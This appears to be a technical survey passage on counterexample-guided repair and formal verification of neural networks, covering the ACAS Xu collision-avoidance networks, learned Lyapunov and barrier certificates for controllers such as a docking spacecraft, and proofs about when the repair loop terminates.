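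A monotonic network also makes other properties easier to verify. If the output rises with every input, its maximum on a box is at the upper corner, so a single evaluation there proves an upper bound for the whole box. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) use this kind of reasoning to certify the safety of systems that are themselves monotonic, including a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. They train a monotonic network as the certificate and check it at finitely many places.

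Construction is therefore usually the better choice for a new predictor with a known list of monotonic features. It guarantees the property from the first training step and adds no solver time to predictions. The envelope makes more sense for a small existing network that its owner cannot easily retrain. The owner can also change which features the monotonicity rule covers without changing the weights, though the solver still needs access to the weights.

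Building monotonicity into a network can also exclude useful components. Tan allows only monotonic components, which rules out the trend in a borrower's balance, x₂ − x₁, because it falls when x₁ rises. Yet the trend plus the total, (x₂ − x₁) + (x₁ + x₂), equals 2x₂, which never falls when either input rises. A verifier or an envelope applies only to the final output, so the network can use components like the trend. Counterexamples also work for rules unrelated to monotonicity. Building in the index's error limits or the robot's rule about mopping near children would require a new type of network for each, whereas the search and retraining steps stay the same.

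## Repairing an aircraft collision-avoidance network

The Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu) advises an unmanned aircraft whether to turn when another aircraft, the intruder, comes near. Some networks built for it break basic safety rules. These rules, such as a limit on a score or a choice between two permitted manoeuvres, are too varied to build into a single type of network. Researchers often use these networks to test repair methods, which change a trained network until it satisfies its specification.

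### From a lookup table to 45 networks

The original system looks up its advice in a table, which Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) describe in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*. Seven quantities define an encounter: the distance (ρ) and direction (θ) to the intruder, the intruder's heading (ψ), the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For 120 million combinations of these, the table lists a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The table takes up more than 2 GB, but older certified aircraft computers need a representation smaller than about 120 MB.

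A network that reproduces the scores needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long to give advice. Julian and colleagues removed the delay by training 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until loss of vertical separation, so that only one has to run at a time. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and outputs the five scores. In ten million simulated encounters, near mid-air collisions were about as frequent with the networks (1.45 per 10,000) as with the table (1.47).

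The networks in the repair experiments have six hidden layers of 50 ReLU nodes. The best advisory has the lowest score, whereas in the table it had the highest. In a name such as N₂,₉, the first number is for the previous advice and the second is for the time until loss of vertical separation. Simulations can't cover every encounter, so in 2017 Katz and colleagues wrote ten safety properties for their verifier, Reluplex.

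### A property and its satisfaction function

Property 2 concerns an intruder that is at least 17 km away and much slower than the aircraft itself. "Clear of conflict" must not then have the worst score of the five. Let y₁ be its score and y₂ to y₅ the scores of the four turns. With distances in feet and speeds in feet per second, the property is:

X: ρ ≥ 55,947.691, own speed ≥ 1,145, intruder's speed ≤ 60

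Y: y₁ ≤ max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅)

Its satisfaction function is

s(y) = max(y₂, y₃, y₄, y₅) − y₁.

Suppose the scores are 0.9, 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. Then s = 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the input is a counterexample. Lowering the first score to 0.6 satisfies the property without changing the network's recommendation, which is still a weak left turn because that has the lowest score. Property 2 is therefore a rather weak requirement.

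Property 8 applies to N₂,₉ when the intruder is behind the aircraft and flying in nearly the same direction. The lowest score must belong to clear of conflict or weak left, which gives

s(y) = min(y₃, y₄, y₅) − min(y₁, y₂).

For more complicated properties, the satisfaction function takes the maximum over conditions joined by "or" and the minimum over conditions joined by "and".

### Search, penalty and a final proof

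In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) look for counterexamples with a global optimiser, which searches the whole input set for the lowest value of s. The optimiser only needs to run the network, so it works with any architecture. Of the three optimisers they compared on property 2, differential evolution was the fastest, but they chose SHGO because it found worse violations. Stopping at the first negative value would have been quicker, but the worst violations led to more successful repairs. Boetius and colleagues later studied whether verifiers should stop at the first violation or find the worst one.

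Retraining starts from the current weights and minimises

J(θ) + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −s(f(xᵢ; θ))),

where J is the original training loss and μᵢ is the penalty weight of the stored counterexample xᵢ. Apart from this weight, the penalty is the label-free loss from Ouroboros. Each weight starts at 1. If the network still breaks the property at xᵢ after training, SpecRepair doubles μᵢ and trains again.

An example with invented numbers shows why the weight has to grow. Suppose the training loss is 0.5, there is one counterexample with s = −3, and raising s by d adds d² to the training loss. Retraining then minimises

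0.5 + d² + μ · max(0, 3 − d).

The minimum is at d = μ/2 until d reaches 3, where the penalty disappears.

| Weight μ | Change d | s after training | Training loss | Weighted penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 4.5 | 4 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 0 | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 |

Any weight of 6 or more would be enough here, but a developer doesn't know this number in advance. A squared penalty, μ(3 − d)², would not be enough at any weight, because the minimum would be at d = 3μ/(1 + μ), which is always below 3. With the original penalty and a large enough weight, the correction stops exactly at the limit, as in Ouroboros, so neighbouring inputs may still break the property.

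SpecRepair calls ERAN, a verifier based on bounds, only when the optimiser finds no more counterexamples, and it aborts if ERAN returns "unknown". One call is usually enough because the optimiser has already found the easy violations. Verification still took most of the time on the aircraft networks, with a median of 265 seconds, compared with 13 for retraining and 6.5 for the counterexample searches. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) describes how to speed up repeated calls by using the proof for one network to help verify a slightly changed version.

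### Results on the aircraft networks

Bauer-Marquart and colleagues set 36 repair tasks with a time limit of three hours. In 33 of them, the goal was to make a network satisfy property 2, with a different network in each task. The other three were to repair N₁,₉ for property 7, N₂,₉ for property 8, and N₂,₉ for a combination of five properties. They didn't have the original training data, so they sampled inputs at random and used the original network's outputs as the correct answers.

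The evaluation compared SpecRepair with three other methods. nRepair sends violating inputs to a modified copy of the network, DL2 adds logical rules to the training loss without proving that the trained network satisfies them, and minimal modification calculates a small change to the weights. ERAN checked the final networks from all four methods. In the table, accuracy is the share of sampled inputs for which the repaired network gives the same advice as the original, and score error is the average difference between the two networks' scores.

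| Method | Proved safe | Still unsafe | Unknown | Out of time | Median accuracy | Median score error | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 33 | 0 | 0 | 93.4% | 6.0 | 10,841 s |
| Minimal modification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 35 | – | – | 10,832 s |

SpecRepair changed the advice far less than nRepair did, but it was much slower. The times are approximate, because an appendix gives SpecRepair's median as 300 seconds instead of 573, and DL2's time is the sum of five runs with different settings.

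Every successful repair was for property 2, and no method repaired the other three tasks. Property 2 covers only about 0.02% of the input range, if the limits in property 7 describe the full range, whereas property 7 forbids strong turns over all of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that SpecRepair can correct a local fault, but not that it can enforce a demanding specification.

Only about 20 of 100,000 random test inputs would fall inside this small region, so the 99.5% accuracy mostly shows that the repair did little damage elsewhere. N₂,₇ counts as a success but has an accuracy of only 14.5%, with a score error of just 0.15. This may be a misprint, or the scores may be so close together that small changes alter their order.

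A repaired network can also agree with the original and still give poor advice. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the original networks with the tables. The networks matched the tables in 92–99% of the states where the tabled advice is "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of those where it is a turn. These tables have about 450 million states in total, not 120 million, so the networks may have been trained on a different version. Still, a repair that preserves the original network's advice also preserves most of these mismatches.

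On image networks, the methods ranked differently for handwritten digits and colour pictures. Each task required the network to label correctly every picture within a small distance of a given one. SpecRepair succeeded in all 100 tasks with handwritten digits, nRepair in 84 and DL2 in 10. On a network for colour pictures, DL2 succeeded in all 100 tasks and SpecRepair in 88, but SpecRepair's networks were more accurate (69.6% against 61.8%). The original network's accuracy was 58.6%, so the extra training probably improved accuracy in ways unrelated to the repair.

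### Calculating the change in the weights

Retraining doesn't show whether a smaller change would have been enough. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020) calculate the smallest one in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, the "minimal modification" method in the comparison. They fix the input and treat the weights of one layer as the unknowns. In their example, the last hidden layer gives (0, 2) and the two outputs are −2 and 2, but the first output should be at least as large as the second. The first hidden node gives zero, so only the weights from the second node matter. These are −1 and 1. If w and v are the changes to them, the requirement is

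2(−1 + w) ≥ 2(1 + v).

Setting w = 1 and v = −1 minimizes the largest change and makes both outputs zero. For the output layer, this minimization is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Changing an earlier layer is harder because the signal still has to pass through ReLUs, and each additional input requires another copy of the remaining layers.

To repair a whole region, Goldberger and colleagues use the usual counterexample-guided loop, but in each round they calculate the smallest change to one layer that corrects all the stored counterexamples. If the loop ends, the final repair is also the smallest change to that layer that satisfies the full property, which ordinary retraining can't guarantee. The loop didn't finish on an ACAS Xu network, where the property permitted only a weak turn or no turn. The first two repairs changed one weight each and the third changed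 two, all by about 0.003 or less. The verifier was still checking the third repair after several days, when they stopped it. *Minimal Multi-Layer Modifications of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) extends the approach to more than one layer.

A small change in the weights can also cause a large change in behaviour. Goldberger and colleagues trained a digit-recognition network to give strange answers to 100 secret pictures, which its owner could use to prove the network was theirs. They calculated the smallest change to the weights that would alter one of these answers. When they minimised the largest change to any single weight, accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 97% to 87% on average. When they minimised the sum of the changes, accuracy averaged 94% but was 56% in the worst case.

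Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, can repair certain regions without a loop. One of their examples is a network that, for x from 0 to 2, computes

f(x) = −max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1).

The network's output must lie between −0.8 and −0.4 for every x from 0.5 to 1.5, but it falls below −0.8 as soon as x exceeds 0.8. Changing a weight can alter both a node's slope and the input at which it switches on. For example, if the second node computes max(0, 2x − 1) instead of max(0, x − 1), it rises more steeply and switches on at x = 0.5 instead of x = 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur separate these effects by using two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which nodes are on, and the other uses the new weights to calculate the output. The output at any input is then a linear function of the weights in the layer being changed.

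Let Δ be the change in the first node's weight. The output is −(1 + Δ)x up to x = 1 and −1 − Δx after that. Both pieces are straight lines, so it is enough to check their ends:

- At x = 0.5, the upper limit requires −0.5 − 0.5Δ ≤ −0.4, so Δ ≥ −0.2.
- At x = 1, the lower limit requires −1 − Δ ≥ −0.8, so Δ ≤ −0.2.
- At x = 1.5, Δ = −0.2 gives an output of −0.7, which is within the limits.

The answer is Δ = −0.2, and the three checks prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in between. If no change to the layer can satisfy the property, the linear program proves that too.

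Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this method to property 8 on N₂,₉, the task that none of the methods in the SpecRepair comparison solved. They repaired the network on ten two-dimensional slices of the input range in 21 seconds. The repaired network stayed correct at all 5,466 test points where the original was correct, whereas ordinary retraining on sampled points introduced errors at 650 of them. The repair also corrected 5,176 of 5,466 counterexamples outside the slices, but the other 290 remained, so the network still violated the full property.

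The restriction to slices is a serious limitation, because ten planes have no volume in a five-dimensional range. Sotoudeh and Thakur used slices because the available methods for finding all the linear pieces could handle only two dimensions on networks of this size. A linear program also can't express "clear of conflict or weak left", so at each corner they required whichever of the two the original network ranked higher. Only changes to the last layer could satisfy these stricter requirements.

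### Provable repair since 2025

*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) extends provable repair to another rule, that a network should not discriminate between two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute such as sex. The method calculates bounds on the outputs for a group of such inputs and uses them to guide the repair towards consistent answers. In the best cases, the repair carried over to 95.93% of a full data set and 93.16% of the entire input space. This is much broader than ten slices, but part of the input space still has no guarantee.

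*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) examines how hard it is to decide whether changing at most k of a network's weights can make every input give a permitted output. This is a different problem from verification because it involves searching over weights as well as inputs. If the new weights must come from a finite grid, the problem is in the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above NP. If they can be any real numbers, the known upper bound is the class ∃∀ℝ. The paper conjectures that the problem is as hard as any in these classes.

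Repair tools usually search over continuous weights and then round the result. Rounding can break a property that holds by only a small margin, so a developer should verify the rounded network.

For ACAS Xu, an alternative to repairing the network is to store the table's advice in binary decision diagrams, as Boniol and colleagues do. Each diagram uses a series of yes-or-no tests on the encounter to find the advice, and shares identical branches to save space. One of their five diagrams has 483,638 nodes. The diagrams give the same advice as the table at every state and need no retraining, and a program can check safety properties on them directly. This works because ACAS Xu already has a table with an answer for every state, and most predictors have no such table.

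## Controllers with a learned stability certificate

A controller is a network that takes the state of a machine, such as its position and speed, as input and outputs an action. The action changes the state, and the new state is the next input. The rules for the ACAS Xu networks concern the advice at a single moment, and a controller can satisfy such a rule at every step and still fail. Suppose a cart has to stop at a mark, and the rule is to push towards it. If the controller pushes so hard that the cart goes from 1 m right of the mark to 1.5 m left of it, then to 2.25 m right, and so on, every push satisfies the rule but the cart never stops at the mark.

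A verifier can check several steps at once by chaining copies of the controller, one per step. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated spacecraft that needed at least 50 steps on average to dock with another, and they doubt that current verifiers could handle a chain that long. They also tried to prove that some quantity, such as the distance to the other craft, always improves within a few steps, but it often didn't when the spacecraft had to manoeuvre near the dock. Finally, they divided the possible states into small cells and tried to prove that no path through the cells forms a loop. This also failed, because the cells only approximate the spacecraft's motion, and some paths through them looped even where the spacecraft would dock.

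### What a certificate has to satisfy

Control theory offers a way to replace the long run with a condition on one step. A second function V, the certificate, assigns every state a number, rather like an energy. Write π(x) for the controller's action in state x and F(x, π(x)) for the state one step later. V is a Lyapunov function if it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step:

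V(F(x, π(x))) < V(x) for every x other than the target.

A barrier function is used to prove safety rather than stability. Usually, its value is above a threshold in all unsafe states, and the developer proves that the value never crosses that threshold as the system runs. Either function can be a neural network trained by the loop.

The property to verify has the same form as before, except that it concerns controller, system and certificate together:

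for all x in X, V(x) − V(F(x, π(x))) > 0.

The left side is the satisfaction function, and a counterexample is a single state from which V fails to fall. Suppose the state is one number x with target 0, and F(x, u) = 2x + u, so that x doubles at every step without control. The controller π(x) = −2.5x then takes x to −0.5x. Let the certificate be

V(x) = max(0, x) + 3·max(0, −x),

a ReLU network with two hidden nodes. At x = 1, V is 1, but the next state is −0.5, where V is 1.5. The state x = 1 is therefore a counterexample, although the system does approach the target (1, −0.5, 0.25 and so on). Changing the certificate to |x| removes the violation. So does changing the controller to −1.5x, which takes 1 to 0.5. The counterexample doesn't show which of the two networks is at fault, which is one reason to train them together.

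Retraining can't remove every counterexample. If the action must stay between −1 and 1, the best any controller can do at x = 1.2 is to move to 1.4. The specification has to exclude such states.

Mandal and colleagues use conditions that combine safety with arrival at a goal. They require numbers α > β and ε > 0 such that:

- V(x) ≤ β in every starting state;
- V(x) ≥ α in every unsafe state;
- whenever V(x) ≤ β and x is outside the goal, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

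V starts at or below β and only falls until the run reaches the goal, so the system cannot enter an unsafe state on the way. If V also has a lowest value, it can't fall by ε forever, so the run must reach the goal.

In the example, V(x) = |x| is a valid certificate for the controller −1.5x, clipped to [−1, 1]. The starting states are |x| ≤ 0.9, the goal is |x| ≤ 0.1 and the unsafe states are |x| ≥ 1. When |x| ≤ 2/3, each step halves x, which lowers V by at least 0.05 outside the goal. When |x| is between 2/3 and 0.9, it becomes 2|x| − 1, which lowers V by at least 0.1. The conditions therefore hold with β = 0.9, α = 1 and ε = 0.05, so the system needs at most 0.9/0.05 = 18 steps to reach the goal. From 0.9 it takes five steps, passing through 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15 to reach 0.075.

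### Docking a spacecraft

The spacecraft in the 2024 study weighs 12 kg and steers in a plane with thrusts of up to 1 newton in each direction. Its state is two positions and two velocities. It must enter a square of 0.7 m around the other craft without breaking a speed limit that rises with distance, from 0.20 m/s at the centre to 0.22 m/s at 10 m. In the model, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the thrust, so the verifier, Marabou, can include the motion among its constraints. The controller has two layers of 20 nodes and the certificate has two layers of 30. Checking that V falls takes one copy of the controller and two of the certificate, or 160 hidden nodes, whereas a chain of 50 controllers would have 2,000.

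Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for good behaviour in simulation, taught most controllers to dock but was less reliable at teaching them to keep a safe speed. Each network was tested in 4,000 simulated runs. A network with two layers of 32 nodes docked every time but kept to the safety rule in only 5% of runs. A network with two layers of 64 nodes docked and kept to the rule in every run, though these tests don't prove that it always will.

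Starting from a controller trained in this way, Mandal and colleagues repeat three steps:

1. Train the controller and the certificate together until the loss is exactly zero. The loss penalises starting states where V is too high and steps on which it falls too little, so it needs no labels.
2. Let Marabou search all states for violations.
3. Sample several states near each counterexample, add them to the training data and go back to step 1 with a lower learning rate.

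Zero loss means that the networks satisfy the conditions at every stored state before Marabou runs. Training also requires V to fall by at least 0.0001 per step at the sampled states, while Marabou only has to prove a fall of 0.0000001. This margin makes the proof easier, but the proven time limit is too long to be useful, since V could take ten million steps to fall from 1 to 0. The proof therefore shows only that the spacecraft eventually docks, though simulation suggests that it does so quickly.

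The plain method succeeded once in 25 attempts, so Mandal and colleagues made two changes. First, they wrapped the certificate network in a small program, a step called filtering. The program returns −10 in the goal and 1.2 in unsafe states without running the network, so the condition on unsafe states holds automatically and the network has less to learn. Second, they trained a chain of controllers, each with its own certificate. The first controller docks from a small square. The next starts from a larger square and only has to reach a state where the first certificate is at most β, and then the first controller takes over.

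Each setting had five trials, each limited to 12 hours. The starting square extends the stated distance from the centre in each direction, and the spacecraft starts at rest. Averages cover only successful trials.

| Starting square | Method | Successes | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | Plain | 1 of 5 | 8 | 3 h 1 min |
| ±1 m | Filtered | 5 of 5 | 5.6 | 1 h 25 min |
| ±2 m | Plain | 0 of 5 | – | – |
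| ±2 m | Filtered | 5 of 5 | 4.8 | 1 h 55 min |
| ±3 m | Filtered | 2 of 5 | 2.5 | 1 h 51 min |
| ±4 m | Filtered | 0 of 5 | – | – |
| ±4 m | Chain of 2 | 5 of 5 | 2.4 | 1 h 46 min |
| ±7 m | Chain of 3 | 5 of 5 | 2.8 | 2 h 50 min |
| ±11 m | Chain of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2.6 | 7 h 44 min |

For the chains, the successes and rounds describe only the last controller, and the time for each earlier controller is that of its fastest trial out of five. All three chains in the table begin with the ±3 m controller, which failed in three of its five trials. The best time for ±11 m, 5.7 hours, therefore applies to a developer who runs five trials of every stage in parallel and keeps the fastest. Chaining still clearly helps. In the 16 chains that Mandal and colleagues tried, all 80 trials of the last stage succeeded, taking between one and nine rounds.

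The proof covers every starting position in the square, but it assumes a simplified model of orbital motion without disturbances. The guarantee ends when the spacecraft reaches the goal, because the conditions don't apply inside it. The original docking benchmark starts 150 m away, so the ±11 m square is still a small part of the task.

### A training region that grows

In the spacecraft study, people chose each starting square in advance. A developer would often prefer to know the whole region of attraction, which is the set of all states from which the system reaches the target. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) estimates this region during training with a Lyapunov function, described by Zubov, that is zero at the target and approaches 1 at the edge of the region.

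One version adds up the squared distance from the target over the entire run and compresses the sum to a value between 0 and 1:

W(x) = tanh(∫₀^∞ x(t)² dt), where x(0) = x.

The system dx/dt = −x + x³ moves toward zero from any start between −1 and 1, and away from zero from any start beyond them. The integral has an exact solution here, W(x) = x²/(2 − x²), which is 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at 0.9, 0.96 at 0.99 and exactly 1 at x = 1. A network trained to approximate W can therefore also be used to estimate roughly where the region of starts that lead to zero ends.

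Li and colleagues use this in the first of two training stages. They pick one batch of states inside the estimated region and another where the network's value is close to 1. Random sampling would seldom produce such batches. For a cart that balances a pole, for example, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box. The box starts small. The program periodically simulates runs from inside the estimated region and enlarges the box to include the farthest points that successful runs reach.

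In the second, counterexample-guided stage, projected gradient descent searches for states where V doesn't decrease. Training continues on a limited-size store of these states until none of them has violated the condition for some time. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, runs only after training. If it finds a violation near the edge of the region, it shrinks the region to exclude that state instead of triggering more training. The parts it has already verified remain valid because the condition now has to hold only on a smaller set.

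An experiment on the cart-pole and a six-variable drone shows why the first stage matters. With counterexample training alone, no controller passed even a test on simulated runs. With the first stage alone, all of them passed that test, but gradient search still found violations. With both stages, every cart-pole controller passed formal verification. Counterexample training can repair a nearly correct pair of networks, but in these systems it did not produce one from scratch.

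The resulting regions were much larger than those of earlier methods, one of which trains on bounds over whole sets of states. For the cart-pole, the volume was 306, compared with 0.93 for the best earlier method, which had succeeded in only one of five runs. The largest ratio, about 150,000, was for the six-variable drone, but that region has not been fully verified, although gradient search found no counterexample.

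For six two-variable problems and the cart-pole, the proof shows that every run from the region enters a small set around the target and stays there, but not that it converges to the target itself. Verification took about 4 seconds for each two-variable system, compared with between 2 minutes and 11 hours using the older solver dReal. The cart-pole took 21 hours. For the six-variable drone, verification took 58 hours and proved only that runs starting in a certain set never leave it.

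### Barrier functions for disturbed systems

Wind or friction can push a real system off its predicted path. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels, 2025) models the next state as F(x, u) + w, where w is any disturbance up to a known size. The barrier function h has the opposite sign to V, and the system must stay in the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0.

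It would be impossible to check every w separately, so they add a margin. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance and w is never larger than w_max, no disturbance can lower h by more than L·w_max. It is enough to find, for each state in the set, an action with

h(F(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(x) + L·w_max,

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. In the one-dimensional example with actions between −1 and 1, take h(x) = r − |x|, so that L = 1. At the edge, |x| = r, the best action leads to 2r − 1, and the condition becomes 1 − r ≥ w_max. A disturbance of 0.05 thus reduces the largest safe r from 1 to 0.95.

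The barrier h is a polynomial of degree two instead of a network, because a computer must solve an optimisation problem involving h at every step of operation. The computer takes the action that an ordinary controller proposes and changes it as little as the condition allows. Training h also involves a neural controller, but verification and operation do not. The verifier checks whether any permitted action satisfies the condition, so a confirmed counterexample is a fault in h, not just a poor choice by the controller. If a box of states becomes very small without a verdict, the verifier returns its midpoint as a possible counterexample, so it can reject a valid barrier but never accepts an invalid one.

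Shakhesi and colleagues obtained a verified barrier in about 8 minutes for a system with two variables and disturbances of up to 0.04 per step. They obtained one for a cart-pole in about 12 minutes but state no disturbance for it. The cart-pole has four variables, but its safety rule and barrier involve only the pole's angle and angular velocity, which evolve independently of the cart's position and speed. The problem therefore effectively has only two variables, and the guarantee doesn't limit how far the cart rolls. Verification time grows exponentially with the number of variables. A barrier also proves only that the system stays in the safe set, not that it reaches a target.

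### Counterexamples from every region

Hyperlyve (2026) simplifies each counterexample search by dividing the domain into regions where the certificate V is linear. V is then positive throughout a region if it is positive at the corners. For a system with continuous motion dx/dt = f(x), V falls if the dot product of its gradient and f(x) is negative. The gradient is constant within a region, so only f can make this condition nonlinear.

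For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V(x) = |x|, V has gradient 1 to the right of zero, so it changes at the rate −x + x³ there. On a domain that extends to 1.2, the search might first find x = 1.05, where V increases at the rate 0.11. Yarbrough and colleagues then run a local search for the worst violation nearby, which moves the point to x = 1.2, where V increases at the rate 0.53. They keep all such points in later rounds and add a new random sample each time. No certificate can succeed in this example, because states beyond 1 move away from zero. Hyperlyve takes the controller and the domain as given, so the developer would have to choose a smaller domain.

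The next table compares the search times, in seconds, with those of two verifiers that stop at their first counterexample. The Lorenz system is a three-variable model of convection, and the robot arm has two joints, four variables and a neural controller. "Late" means a round in which the certificate was almost valid.

| System and round | α,β-CROWN, first | Vibecheck, first | Hyperlyve, first | Hyperlyve, all regions | Counterexamples |
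|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, early | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 11.8 | 221 |
| Lorenz, late | 47.3 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 11.8 | 1 |
| Robot arm, early | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 136.2 | 545 |
| Robot arm, late | 3,159.7 | over 3,600 | 13.2 | 124.9 | 1 |

In early rounds any method finds a violation quickly, and Hyperlyve's advantage is that it returns more of them. In late rounds the last violation is hard to find, and dividing the domain into regions saves most of the search time. The whole loop took 43 seconds for Lorenz, 77 seconds for a ten-variable epidemic model and 53 minutes for the arm. Yarbrough and colleagues argue that counterexamples from across the domain improve training. This is plausible, but they don't report the number of rounds or compare their approach with training on one counterexample at a time.

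The loop stops when every region passes. This test is exact if the program may split regions without limit, apart from a tiny box around the target, 0.000001 in each direction, which rounding errors force it to leave out. But the test doesn't check that runs stay inside the domain. One of the benchmark systems is

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂

on the square from −10 to 10. At the corner (10, 10), x₁ grows at a rate of 90, so the state leaves the square at once and enters an area where nobody has checked V. By itself, the certificate therefore proves convergence only from states inside a level set of V that fits within the square. Li and colleagues avoid this gap by also checking the direction of motion on the boundary.

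### Training with a falsifier alone

A developer can also train a controller on counterexamples without a certificate. *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training of Neural Networks* (Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2019) trains a neural network to keep a vehicle within a fixed distance of a planned path. A model-predictive controller, which plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step, supplies the correct actions for the first training set. A falsifier then combines random sampling with gradient descent to search for starting points from which the trained network lets the vehicle leave the permitted region. The model-predictive controller supplies correct actions for these cases too, and training continues until the falsifier finds no more counterexamples within its computing budget.

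This approach proves nothing about starting points the falsifier did not try. But each counterexample it finds is a run in which the simulated vehicle fails, while a violation of a certificate's conditions may only be a flaw in V. Li and colleagues saw this difference in their largest system, a drone with twelve variables. Long gradient searches often still found states where V did not fall, yet more than a million simulated runs from the estimated region all reached the target. They had no proof for this drone, so their evidence that the controller works is limited to the starting points they tried, as a falsifier's is.

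## When the loop ends with zero violations

A loop that stops only when a verifier proves there are no violations may never stop. Boetius and colleagues proved that it ends for linear models and single neurons, and found cases in which it can run forever. They left open whether it must end for a neural network on a bounded input range, which is the case that matters most in practice.

The proofs concern an idealised loop. In each round, training finds weights that minimise the loss J among all weights that satisfy the rule at every stored counterexample. The verifier then returns the most-violating counterexample. If the loop ends with zero violations, the final weights minimise J among all weights that satisfy the rule everywhere. Any such weights with a lower loss would also have satisfied the rule at the stored counterexamples, so the final weights would not have been the minimum in the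 last round. If training finds only a local minimum, the final weights are a local minimum among weights that satisfy the rule everywhere.

### Models whose worst input is at a corner

Suppose a linear model calculates taxi fares as a + b·distance + c·hour, for distances from 0 to 50 km and hours from 0 to 24, and no fare may be below 3 euros. The fare changes at a constant rate in each direction, so the lowest fare in this rectangle is at one of its four corners. The loop therefore needs at most four counterexamples:

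1. The verifier returns a corner where the fare is too low.
2. Training finds weights that satisfy the rule at this corner and at all corners stored earlier.
3. The next counterexample is also a corner, and it must be a new one because the model obeys the rule at the stored ones.
4. Once all four corners are in the store, no counterexample can remain.

Boetius and colleagues prove this for every closed polytope, a bounded region with flat sides, if the satisfaction function is linear in the input. The result covers linear regression, linear support vector machines and multi-layer networks without activation functions, with any training loss. It assumes that training finds weights that satisfy the stored constraints whenever such weights exist. If none exist, the loop ends with that finding. The loop could still take very long, because a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, which is 32 for five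 inputs but about 268 million for the 28 inputs of the robot experiment.

A second theorem covers single ReLU and sigmoid neurons on a box. Their output is not linear, but as one input increases and the others stay fixed, it either never falls or never rises. From any worst input, one can therefore move the first coordinate to a side of the box without raising the satisfaction function. Repeating this for every coordinate leads to a corner that is just as bad. This step is necessary because a ReLU neuron can have many equally bad inputs. For example, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) is zero at every point of the unit square with x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. If the rule requires at least 0.1, the verifier may return (0.3, 0.4), which the program can replace with (0, 0).

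With a hidden layer, the corner argument fails. Two ReLU nodes are enough to compute

|x − c| = max(0, x − c) + max(0, c − x),

which is lowest at x = c. This point can be anywhere in the range, and it moves whenever training changes c.

Both proofs also require the store to keep every corner. Take the two rules from the forgetting example, f(1) ≥ 1 and f(0.5) ≤ 0 for f(x) = a + bx, and let J be the squared distance of (a, b) from (0, 0). If the store has room for only one point, minimizing J gives (0.5, 0.5) under the first rule and (0, 0) under the second. Each model breaks the other rule, so the loop alternates between them forever. Only two counterexamples ever occur, but step 3 fails because the model no longer has to obey the rule at the discarded point.

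Discarding may still work in practice. Mutapcic and Boyd (2009), in *Cutting-set methods for robust convex optimization with pessimizing oracles*, apply the same loop to convex problems, where every local minimum is also global. When they kept only the 250 most violated constraints in a test with 50 variables, the loop still approached the optimal value, though more slowly and erratically. Their proof does not cover discarded constraints, but they note that it can be extended.

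### Repairing a linear index without a loop

If the worst inputs are always corners, a developer can list all the corners in advance and needs no verifier. Boetius and colleagues used this to repair learned database indexes. Each index had a small network that chose one of ten linear models, and the chosen model predicted a key's position in a table of 190,000 keys. Each rule for a linear model covers an interval of keys. Because the model is linear, the rule holds throughout the interval if it holds at both ends. Repairing the model then means choosing the slope and intercept that minimise the squared error under finitely many linear constraints. This is a quadratic program, and a standard solver finds the best answer directly. Zavatteri and colleagues solved the same type of problem to correct a single output.

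The table shows the share of 100 models that satisfied their specification in the end, including those that satisfied it from the start.

| Method | Error of at most 100 positions | Error of at most 150 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Ouroboros | 30% | 77% |
| SpecRepair | 58% | 94% |
| Quadratic programming | 72% | 97% |

The quadratic program is exact apart from a safety margin of 0.01 positions, so if it fails, no straight line meets the requirement with that margin. At the stricter limit, 28 models therefore could not be repaired. Of the 72 that could, SpecRepair failed on at least 14 and Ouroboros on at least 42.

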